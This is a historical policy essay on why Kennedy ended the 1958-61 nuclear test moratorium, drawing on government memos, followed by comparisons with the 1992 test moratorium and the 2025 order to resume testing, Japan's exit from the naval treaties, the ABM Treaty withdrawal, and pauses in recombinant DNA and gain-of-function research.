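The moratorium also did more harm the longer it lasted. Seaborg remembers a feeling that the weapons laboratories were "deteriorating rapidly". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, complained more and more loudly. The White House was already managing this committee in March, when John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, advised against testing until the United States had made every reasonable effort to get a treaty. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, passed McCloy's paper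 to Kennedy with a note: "you are not the real target—Joint Committee is". The note survives with the paper, *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*.

On 22 April Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, how important it was to test. McNamara said it was important for getting a bigger explosion from a warhead of the same weight, defending against enemy missiles, and developing specialised weapons. A month later Kennedy asked how other countries would react if the United States went first. Officials willing to guess said the reaction would be very bad if it happened suddenly. He concluded that the decision would be close, that it might be better to wait, and that meanwhile the government should begin preparing public opinion.

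At his birthday dinner in late May, Kennedy told Seaborg that he doubted there was any need to test. Seaborg thinks the turning point came a few days later in Vienna, where Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and found him immovable. After that, Kennedy seemed to regard resuming tests as only a matter of time, though he never told Seaborg so directly.

By the summer, public opinion had also turned in favor of testing. In a Gallup poll, Americans who wanted the country to resume tests at that time outnumbered those who did not by about two to one, but Kennedy still waited.

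### The Panofsky panel finds no hurry

In late June Kennedy announced that a panel of scientists would study whether the country needed to test. The panel, led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, reported in July. It was not a group of disarmament advocates, since its members included the directors of both weapons laboratories, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and John Foster of Livermore. The panel concluded that no test then under discussion was urgent enough to make a reasonable delay critical, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. The president could therefore decide mainly on non-technical grounds.

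The panel judged that if neither country tested, the United States would keep some technical superiority for a while. If both tested, they would probably end up about level. If only the Soviet Union tested, secretly and underground, it could pull ahead in as little as three or four years. A moratorium therefore suited the United States better than open competition as long as both sides kept it, but the panel admitted that nobody could tell whether the Soviet Union was doing so.

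The panel also thought the Soviet Union had a strong incentive to test, particularly if it wanted smaller, more mobile missiles, but the panel did not predict when it would test.

The Pentagon disagreed with the panel more about emphasis than about timing. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)* (1961), Harold Brown, who oversaw weapons research for McNamara, found a stronger technical case for testing than the panel had, and wanted underground tests as soon as they were "politically expedient". But he agreed that a few more months' delay was unlikely to have a substantial military effect.

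The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, rejected many of the panel's judgments. In *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, Bundy called their reply "very bad" and questioned whether the Chiefs could substantiate their criticisms. He added that professional soldiers tended to think about what their own side could do with a new weapon and to play down what the enemy could do with the same opportunity.

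### Why Kennedy had not resumed by 30 August

By late July Kennedy had a plan for ending the talks without taking the blame. Bundy (1961) recorded in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would return to Geneva in August for "one last try". If that failed, Kennedy would announce that no workable treaty was possible and take the matter to the United Nations. At some point he might quietly authorise stand-by preparations for tests that would begin no earlier than 1962.

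The National Security Council discussed the panel's report on 8 August. Kennedy asked Panofsky and the two laboratory directors whether they would test if they knew that the Soviet Union was not testing. Foster said yes. Panofsky gave an equivocal answer that Seaborg took for a no, and Bradbury seemed to lean the same way. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wanted to test regardless.

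Accounts of the military's position at this meeting differ. Seaborg remembers General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pleading for immediate tests. In the minutes, published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Lemnitzer accepts a "reasonable delay", depending on what that means, and says the Chiefs are not currently asking for atmospheric tests.

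According to the same minutes, Kennedy said, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but called the coming session of the UN General Assembly a serious problem. This is the best piece of evidence that he had decided to resume testing before the Soviet Union acted. However, Bundy drafted the minutes on 5 September, the day Kennedy announced new tests, so hindsight may have made the remark sound firmer than it was.

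Papers from before the Soviet announcement also show Kennedy close to acting, though less decided. On 17 August he suggested that the AEC might announce in about a month that it was beginning to prepare for tests. The next day Dean (1961), in *Memorandum from Dean to McCloy, August 18*, asked him to say nothing in public while Dean was in Geneva or the UN was in session, but did not object to a private order to prepare. To lessen the outcry, Seaborg meanwhile proposed that the government announce its intention to resume, then treat individual tests as military secrets and answer every question with "no comment". He also suggested giving research contracts to universities near the test site, because their instruments would detect the explosions.

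Kennedy had several reasons to hold off on testing. Tests would have lost him support at the UN when he wanted it because of the Berlin crisis. East Germany had begun closing the border in Berlin on 13 August. His own experts had told him he would lose little by waiting. Testing might also have helped Khrushchev. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, believed the Russians were hoping that America would test first and free them to follow.

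### From the announcement to the Nevada test

Moscow announced at 7 p.m. Washington time on Wednesday 30 August that it would resume testing. American intelligence had picked up the news in advance, so the White House could reply two hours later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Bundy telephoned Seaborg that evening to ask how soon the United States could test. Seaborg replied in the *Letter from Seaborg to Bundy, August 30* that he had the impression Bundy wanted to start soon "primarily for strategic and not necessarily for technical reasons". He said the AEC could conduct a test in a week or two, but the test would have too few instruments to teach them much and would use up one of a limited number of underground sites. A properly planned series would take four or five weeks to start.

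On Thursday the National Security Council began drafting a statement that Kennedy had reluctantly decided to resume nuclear testing. Edward Murrow, head of the government's information agency, and others wanted to keep the world's anger on the Soviet Union for a few days, and Kennedy held the statement back. Later that morning he told the leaders of Congress that he was ordering preparations for tests before the end of September. Most or all of them agreed to keep this quiet. The White House publicly called the American stockpile "wholly adequate" for the country's defence.

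In his *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, Adlai Stevenson suggested waiting a day or two for neutral countries to react and then taking the matter to the Security Council. McCloy saw little use in this. In his reply, the *Memorandum From the President’s Special Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy)*, he assumed that the United States would test and that the question was "merely one of when".

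The first Soviet explosion came on Friday 1 September. That weekend Kennedy and Macmillan proposed that all three countries stop testing in the atmosphere, without inspectors, and gave Khrushchev until 9 September to answer. Seaborg had assured officials that American instruments could detect even very small atmospheric tests. The offer allowed underground testing, so accepting it would have restored only part of the moratorium.

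By Tuesday 5 September, American instruments had detected a third Soviet test. Bundy telephoned Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to say that Kennedy had run out of patience and wanted to announce underground tests. Rusk preferred to wait until the next morning, when the leaders of the non-aligned countries would have left their conference in Belgrade. Bundy replied that Kennedy felt "his flank needs to be guarded", according to an assistant's notes of the call, Bernau's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1961). The announcement went out at 5 p.m., four days before Khrushchev's deadline.

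Bundy did not say which flank he meant, but it may have been critics in Congress, or allies who wondered whether Kennedy would stand firm over Berlin. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, reports in his memoir *A Thousand Days* (1965) that Kennedy explained the decision to Stevenson that day by saying the Russians had spat in America's eye three times. Kennedy said he could not sit back and do nothing after Khrushchev's successes in space, Cuba and Berlin. He added that he did not know whether the decision was right.

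Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September and made any end to testing conditional on a German peace treaty and complete disarmament, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, an unsigned repost of the day's news. On 12 September the Americans chose a device and a date. They could move quickly because the government had already dug tunnels in Nevada for research on detecting underground explosions.

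The test took place at about 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 15 September. Seaborg telephoned Kennedy within minutes, and Kennedy announced it immediately. Kennedy had promised that the test would produce no fallout, but within two hours some radioactive gas had leaked. A seismologist at Berkeley had also detected the explosion and announced it, so Seaborg's idea of testing in secret would have required seismologists to keep quiet.

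Kennedy had insisted on a meaningful test rather than a gesture. But the explosion came 16 days after Seaborg's letter, much less than the four or five weeks he wanted for a planned series. This haste suggests that the test's purpose was more political than scientific.

### The longer road to the atmosphere

Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing almost eight months after the first Soviet test. The Joint Chiefs had argued for it since 29 September. *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29* explained that they had recommended starting with other tests only because of the political impact of atmospheric testing, and that the Soviet tests had changed this. McNamara was so sure Kennedy would agree that on 9 October he ordered the Pentagon to start planning. This dismayed the White House, and McNamara partly drew back.

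At that point Kennedy was looking for a way to condemn the Soviet tests. On 17 October he telephoned Seaborg to ask whether fallout from a 50-megaton bomb that Khrushchev had promised to explode would endanger humanity as a whole. Seaborg said he could not honestly claim that it would. His answer also weakened the case against American tests, because his scientists expected them to produce much less fallout than the Soviet series. The Soviet Union set off the bomb on 30 October.

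Macmillan proposed that Britain and America promise not to test in the atmosphere for six months. Seaborg advised Kennedy against such a long commitment and suggested two months at most. Kennedy made no such promise. On 2 November he announced that the country was preparing to test in the atmosphere but would do so only for security, never for psychological or political reasons. Gallup found Americans about evenly split that autumn on whether to hold such tests.

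A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the Soviet explosions by analyzing their airborne debris. It found large gains, especially in powerful thermonuclear warheads, but did not conclude that the Soviet Union was ahead overall. Herbert Scoville briefed senior officials on the results on 22 November, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He said the early explosions had shown only moderate improvement but the later ones were more significant. He estimated that the Soviet Union had been making practical preparations for the tests since the spring of 1961, while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

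Seaborg told the meeting that he would be willing to freeze both countries' weapons as they stood, but he worried that a treaty banning tests would not ban preparations for tests. The Soviet Union could spend several years designing new weapons, then leave the treaty and test them all in a few weeks. An American government that meant to keep its word would find that hard to do. Companies that prepared for a restart during an AI hold would raise the same worry.

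Seaborg told Kennedy in a letter a week later that American laboratories had suffered in just this way. They had spent three years improving weapons that they could stockpile without testing, and had neglected bolder ideas. The longer the moratorium lasted, therefore, the more the United States lost by staying in it. Seaborg's committee had reviewed 49 possible tests and recommended 27. Bundy read the letter with some impatience. He wrote "not impressive" beside the section on battlefield weapons and "Spell this out" next to a claim that the Soviet gains might prove decisive.

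Bundy soon partly changed his mind. He had argued that the country should hold no tests because no single one was important. After a long meeting with Kennedy on 30 November, he told colleagues that the tests were valuable for their cumulative effect. Seaborg wrote in his journal that Kennedy had decided at that meeting to resume atmospheric testing, though Seaborg may have heard what he expected to hear. Bundy thought Kennedy had been "carefully non-committal", and his own order the next day stated that the president had reserved judgment.

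Three weeks later, in Bermuda, Kennedy told Macmillan he had concluded that America must test in the atmosphere. He wanted to use Christmas Island, a remote British possession in the Pacific, partly to avoid a mushroom cloud over Nevada. Macmillan reluctantly agreed to support the preparations and later allowed the use of the island, on condition that the Americans tied any announcement to a new disarmament proposal.

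Even then Kennedy hesitated. On 2 February 1962, after a long briefing on Soviet progress, he wondered whether it would be better to agree to a ban on atmospheric tests immediately. Seaborg answered that if the Soviet Union broke the ban in two years, the laboratories would be even weaker. Two weeks later, the Joint Chiefs argued in the *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to President Kennedy, February 16* that there was an "urgent military requirement" for tests.

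The National Security Council reviewed the decision on 27 February. McNamara and Vice President Lyndon Johnson wanted to resume testing, and Rusk agreed but wanted a few weeks of talks in Geneva first. Stevenson said nobody had made the technical case for testing. Lemnitzer reported that the Joint Chiefs opposed signing the treaty the United States had proposed in April 1961 even if the Soviet Union accepted it, so their opposition to a ban no longer depended on the fear that the Soviets would refuse inspectors.

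Kennedy announced the decision on television on 2 March, saying that the United States would test in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty with inspection. He said that another Soviet test series might give Moscow superiority if the West stood still, but did not claim that the earlier tests had already done so. He also said that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

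Talks reopened in Geneva on 14 March and made little progress. At the final review in April, Kennedy asked whether a photographer could get a picture of a mushroom cloud, and he seemed to be the only one worried about radiation in milk, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 23 April he asked Rusk about offering Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests once both countries had finished their next series. The American series began at Christmas Island two days later and lasted until November.

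The delay was only partly due to restraint, since the AEC and the military needed months to build devices, send ships and install instruments. From November they were working towards a date around 1 April, so Kennedy gave up very little testing time by waiting to decide.

### What moved him

Military need explains the underground tests poorly. The country's best-informed scientists had told Kennedy six weeks earlier that he could wait, and his own spokesmen had just called the arsenal adequate. Military need explains the atmospheric tests better, because the Soviet series had produced real gains. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, saw no "critical requirements" for atmospheric tests even after the Soviet Union had begun its own, according to the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. He later thought they would help the military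 but that the country would be safe without them. Bethe said publicly in January 1962 that he saw little need for them.

The Berlin crisis did more to set the timing in September. Kennedy was trying to persuade Khrushchev that America would fight for West Berlin if it had to, and he feared that doing nothing would suggest it wouldn't. Bundy's interest in a quick test "for strategic reasons", as Seaborg understood it, fits this explanation well.

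Congress could complain but could not order a test, and no vote forced Kennedy to resume testing. Congress had more influence over what could replace the moratorium. In November 1961 Rusk argued that Dean could no longer sign even America's own draft treaty, because the administration had not consulted Congress and could not be sure that the Senate would approve the treaty or that Congress would pay for the inspections. In Putnam's terms, the set of deals the Senate would accept had shrunk at the same time as the Soviet Union lost interest in all of them.

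Public opinion does not match Kennedy's decisions well either. In the summer of 1961 most people with a view favoured new tests, but he waited. That autumn the public was divided over tests in the atmosphere, but he began preparing for them. By early 1962 a clear majority supported them, so going ahead did him little political harm at home, but opinion shifted after he had told Macmillan of his decision.

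These papers probably understate the influence of domestic politics, because Kennedy was his own expert on elections and had no reason to ask for memos about them. In his note of 8 August, Bundy considered the politics of testing at home and abroad, then told Kennedy, "I doubt if you need any help on the national side." Bundy did point out that Eisenhower's support would be "invaluable at home" if Kennedy decided not to test, which suggests that both men expected that decision to cause political trouble at home.

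Seaborg's testimony has its own bias. He recorded it for the Kennedy Library about seven months after the assassination, and he stresses Kennedy's reluctance to test throughout. Documents from the time support him, including Kennedy's order that the atmospheric series be as short as possible. But affection for Kennedy may partly explain why Seaborg portrays him as forced along by events.

### Did domestic pressure end the moratorium?

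Anyone who attributes the decision to domestic pressure has to explain why that pressure failed for so long. The Joint Chiefs, the laboratories and their allies in Congress had most of their arguments ready by 1959, but neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy gave way. The most likely explanation is that a president who tested first would have been blamed around the world for a gain that his own experts called small. On 30 August 1961, Khrushchev's government removed most of that risk by announcing that it would resume testing, and within a day American officials were drafting their own announcement.

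But the moratorium was already in poor health. Kennedy was about a month away from announcing preparations, and he had a plan under which tests could begin in January 1962. On that schedule, the Soviet Union brought the first American test forward by at least three and a half months:

15 September 1961 to 1 January 1962 = 108 days.

That is a small effect for an event often credited with the whole decision. The pressure had slowly convinced Kennedy that the talks were hopeless and that an unpoliced moratorium could not last forever. It was not purely domestic, because his meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna did much to convince him.

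Kennedy might still have delayed the plan. He had put the decision off since April, and Bundy told him in August that he could wait a year or two beyond early 1962 if it seemed politically desirable. If the UN had passed a strong resolution or Khrushchev had accepted more inspections, the moratorium could have lasted well into 1962. A reasonable guess is that without the Soviet tests the United States would have resumed underground testing some time that year.

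The Soviet tests were probably decisive, however, in the American decision to resume testing in the atmosphere. In August 1961 even the Joint Chiefs were not asking for atmospheric tests, and Kennedy disliked them throughout. Without a Soviet atmospheric series to answer, he would have had neither the military argument nor the political cover to resume them.

The documents suggest that domestic pressure had brought Kennedy close to resuming underground nuclear tests and would probably have led him to do so even if the Soviet Union had not resumed testing first. It was nowhere near enough to make him resume atmospheric tests until the Soviet Union did.

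### The pressure on Khrushchev

Khrushchev was under pressure from his own military. McCloy, who visited him that summer, told the National Security Council on 8 August that Khrushchev had complained about it. Khrushchev had also called 100-megaton bombs an economical way to use his large rockets. Seaborg heard a similar report in which the pressure came from Soviet scientists. Burr and Montford conclude that the military was pushing Khrushchev to end the moratorium.

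A leader who is about to break a promise has an obvious reason to tell foreigners that his generals are forcing him to. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later gave a different account. At a Kremlin meeting on 10 July, Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that he had decided to test. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of everyone. At least one leading scientist therefore opposed testing, and Khrushchev himself seems to have been eager to resume it.

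Over lunch in November, the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, gave Dean another explanation for why Moscow had broken the moratorium. He said Moscow had tested because it feared America was ahead and because Washington had threatened to use nuclear weapons over Berlin. The American experts also thought America was ahead. A moratorium that froze this lead was easier for Washington to keep than for Moscow.

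If Soviet generals pushed Khrushchev into testing, then domestic pressure did end the moratorium, but in Moscow rather than Washington. American officials could do little about that pressure. At most, they could have offered a treaty that Khrushchev could present to his own side as a gain, but he considered inspection itself a threat. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

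### A ban the Joint Chiefs could accept

Kennedy continued to refuse another moratorium without inspection. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada while American and Soviet officials talked, but he said he had no intention of accepting another indefinite moratorium. The talks failed within days, and testing resumed in February. In April the Joint Chiefs argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead.

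That summer Khrushchev agreed to a ban that needed no inspectors on his territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. It did not ban underground tests. The United States insisted on a clause that let a country withdraw with three months' notice if events put its supreme interests at risk.

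The Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it, as Burr and Montford point out. They began their review by deliberately setting aside their earlier positions, according to the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They then supported ratification on four conditions:

- The government would carry on a full and continuous programme of underground tests.
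- It would maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
- It would stay ready to test in the atmosphere promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it.
- It would improve its ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The four conditions addressed complaints that the laboratories had declined during the old moratorium, that the United States had been slow to resume testing afterward, and that nobody had known whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Kennedy accepted all four, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

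The administration kept the Joint Chiefs' support by letting most of the weapons work continue. The same month diplomats signed the treaty, the Pentagon and the AEC started preparing more powerful underground tests. The Panofsky panel had found in 1961 that testing only underground would not seriously limit the range of weapons the country could develop, though some tests would be harder and more expensive. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the United States held hundreds more underground tests before beginning another moratorium in 1992.

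## Other restraints that ended, and some that lasted

The American moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1992 has lasted 34 years, more than ten times as long as the one Kennedy ended. President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025, but the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since. Japan left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s after a long campaign by its navy. American supporters of missile defence spent nearly 19 years getting the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Biologists have paused dangerous experiments several times and usually restarted them under new rules.

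### Work for the weapons laboratories

Congress imposed the 1992 moratorium on nuclear testing through a spending bill. The provision banned tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more before a complete ban from October 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected to the provision, but a month before he faced re-election he signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas.

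President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and never held the 15 tests. The law's ban would lapse as soon as another country tested after September 1996. India tested in May 1998, which ended the legal ban, but Clinton still did not test. Since then the moratorium has rested on presidential policy, as Eisenhower's did. In 1961 the United States had responded to a rival's tests with one of its own within two weeks. Far fewer people in Washington were pressing for a test in 1998.

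One reason was that the weapons laboratories had other work. The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Congress set up in 1993, pays them to keep old warheads reliable without exploding any. The laboratories simulate explosions on supercomputers, study fusion with a $3.5 billion laser at Livermore, and compress plutonium in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year their directors tell the president whether they need a test. Clinton promised in 1995 that he would be prepared to leave a test ban if the directors could no longer vouch for an important type of weapon.

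The programme supports about 65,500 contract workers at the laboratories, factories and sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons (Department of Energy, 2025). ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) puts the year's budget for weapons work at $20.4 billion.

The United States also gains from the moratorium because it has held more than 1,000 tests, while China has held about 45. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expect new American tests to prompt tests elsewhere, which would help other countries catch up. But Kennedy's advisers made a similar argument about the American lead in 1961, and that moratorium still ended. The Cold War had ended by 1992, and detection has improved greatly since. More than 90 percent of the global monitoring network's 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready, its head told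 Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. Stewardship probably helped the moratorium last, but nobody can separate its effect from these other changes.

The officials who run the programme now want more weapons from it. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the laboratories, called stewardship science essential but said it had come "at the expense of production" (Salem, 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*). In April, he told Congress that the agency would focus on producing weapons quickly (Williams, 2026). This work also keeps the laboratories busy without nuclear explosions, but it does little to fulfil the hope that a test ban would stop the arms race.

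### What followed Trump's order

On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons immediately, "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some of his supporters had wanted this for years. His first administration discussed a test in 2020, and Robert O'Brien, his former national security adviser, called for new tests in 2024.

Trump did not explain what kind of test he meant. *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he did not think the order meant nuclear explosions. Wright, Williams and the heads of the laboratories planned to go to the White House to argue against explosive tests, according to a CNN report relayed in Particle News' *Energy Nuclear Chiefs Seek to Steer Trump Away From Explosive Nuclear Tests*. In 1961, the director of Livermore had favored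 explosive tests.

The State Department took the order more literally. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, its assistant secretary for arms control, said the United States would match the low-yield tests it accuses Russia and China of conducting in secret (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). American officials claim that China muffled a test in June 2020 by detonating it in a large cavity, a method Albert Latter described in 1959. They say a station in the global monitoring network picked up the signal (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

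Part of the dispute is about what counts as a test. The United States rules out any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which never came into force, does not define a test explosion, and Russia and China may read their own promises more loosely. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, defends the order by citing decades of American suspicion about Chinese tests. Kimball (2025), who leads the Arms Control Association, instead wants the five main nuclear powers to settle such suspicions through technical talks.

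Officials have done little to carry out the order. An NNSA memo of 11 February told staff to execute it but listed the next steps as undecided, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026). The agency's budget request for 2027 would raise spending on weapons by about a third but has no line for nuclear testing, ExchangeMonitor reports.

Congress has not forced a decision on nuclear testing either way. Some Republican Senate offices considered proposing that the Energy Department prepare for very small explosive tests, but the Senate Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing in June, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. Representative Steven Horsford, whose state of Nevada contains the test site, proposed a much stronger restraint than the present one. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Horsford,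 2026) would allow a test only after 180 days' notice and a joint resolution backed by two thirds of the Senate, even if another country had tested first.

In August Yeaw said that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume nuclear testing, according to Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. NNSA (2026) announced that on 30 September it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. Three weeks later the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

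Russia says it will answer any nuclear test with proportionate measures. On 15 November its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged all nuclear powers to keep their moratoria, but he thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). Four days later Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

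The time needed to prepare a nuclear test may now protect the moratorium more than any promise does. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that a contained underground test would take at least 36 months to prepare. By that estimate, to hold one before Trump leaves office in January 2029, the agency would have had to start by January 2026, a month before it issued a memo that left the next steps undecided. The association opposes testing, however, and the agency said in 2017 that it could hold a simple test with few instruments in 6 to 10 months. Trump could therefore still order a test as a political gesture of the kind Kennedy tried to avoid.

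### The Japanese navy's campaign

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, accepted the ratio because his country could not afford a shipbuilding race with America. The navy already took about a third of the national budget. The minister's chief naval expert, Katō Hiroharu, wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60 and spent years trying to undo the result.

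The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navy could keep building ships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and held Japan to about 60 percent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it over the protests of Katō Hiroharu, by then chief of the naval general staff. Opponents accused Hamaguchi of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces.

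Leaders who might have defended the treaties had to fear for their lives as well as their careers. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. Young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. Ōsumi Mineo, the navy minister, then pushed several pro-treaty admirals into retirement.

The navy also warned the public of a crisis in 1935 and 1936, when the powers were due to renegotiate the limits. It found allies outside the services, such as the Imperial Bar Association of Japan, whose *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty* (1934) demanded an end to that treaty in July. Okada Keisuke, an admiral who had helped get the London treaty approved, became prime minister the same month, and even he agreed to leave the Washington treaty.

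Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. *WASHINGTON TREATY* (Waikato Times, 1934) reports that senior officers had joyfully sent the news by wireless to every squadron and naval base. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed America's regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. *NAVAL TREATY*, a report in the newspaper collection Papers Past, quotes The Times of London calling the step "universally foreseen".

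Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty although no rival had broken it. Under the treaty, a country that gave notice by the end of 1934 could leave at the end of 1936. Japan used those two years to design battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and laid down the first in November 1937.

Japan had gained more from the limits than its navy admitted. The American economy was several times as large as Japan's, so a ratio of five to three held the United States well below what it could have built. Yamamoto Isoroku, who represented Japan at the London talks in 1934, is said to have liked the ratio for this reason. After the treaties ended, the United States began building warships on a scale Japan could not match.

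### Missile defence and two elections

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, so that neither side would need ever more warheads to overcome the other's defences. Each country could keep one defended site and continue research. The United States opened its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months because it cost too much for the little it could protect.

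Serious pressure to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty began in March 1983, when President Reagan called for a shield against Soviet missiles. The treaty allowed laboratory research on such a shield, so the government could legally spend billions of dollars on it. Unlike the stockpile stewardship programme, which gave laboratories a substitute for nuclear testing, this research gave engineers something to deploy. Contractors and researchers then had a reason to want the treaty ended, and its opponents could point to actual designs.

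Republicans promised a national missile defence in their platform for the 1994 congressional elections and won both chambers. Clinton vetoed a defence bill in 1995 partly because it required such a system. Opposing missile defence became much harder in August 1998, when North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Weeks earlier, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had warned that a hostile state could build a long-range missile within about five years.

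The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 made it American policy to deploy a limited defence "as soon as is technologically possible". The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 3. Many Democrats voted for it after the Senate added a second policy, to seek further cuts in Russian nuclear forces. Clinton signed it but said he had not yet decided whether to deploy anything. The law did not withdraw the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or set a deployment date, so a senator could support missile defence without voting to break a promise to Russia.

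In September 2000, after two failed interception tests, Clinton left the decision on deploying a missile defence to his successor. George W. Bush, who had campaigned for a larger defence, won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Al Gore would probably have tried to amend the treaty before leaving it. The election decided who could withdraw from the treaty, though few people had chosen a candidate because of missile defence.

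Bush had already said in May 2001, four months before the attacks of 11 September, that the country had to move beyond the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The attacks weakened his opponents. Days earlier, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to restrict missile tests that would break the treaty, but after the attacks they dropped the restriction to avoid a partisan fight over defence. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December, without asking Congress. Thirty-two members of the House sued him, and a judge dismissed the case.

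The treaty ended in June 2002. Russia answered by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Leaving therefore did Bush little harm at the time.

### Biologists who stopped and started again

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from viruses that cause tumours. Other genetic research continued.

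The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged more dangerous. They advised against a few experiments entirely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976.

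The scientists who wanted to resume recombinant DNA research were largely the ones who had paused it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter calling for the pause, had helped invent the technique, and their universities applied for a patent on it while the pause was in force. The scientists also hoped to avoid a law. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in the late 1970s and passed none. The NIH relaxed its guidelines starting in 1979, as experience suggested most experiments were safer than people had feared.

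Influenza researchers tried something similar in January 2012. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, 39 researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days. They ended the pause on 23 January 2013, 369 days after announcing it, because governments had needed longer than they expected to write safety rules. They said scientists should still wait in countries that had not finished their rules, including the United States, which published its funding rules the next month.

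The American government imposed the next pause itself, in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped funding new gain-of-function research, meaning studies expected to make viruses more dangerous, on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten go ahead, some because they helped to develop vaccines or animal tests. Without these exceptions, virologists would have had a much stronger case for ending the pause early.

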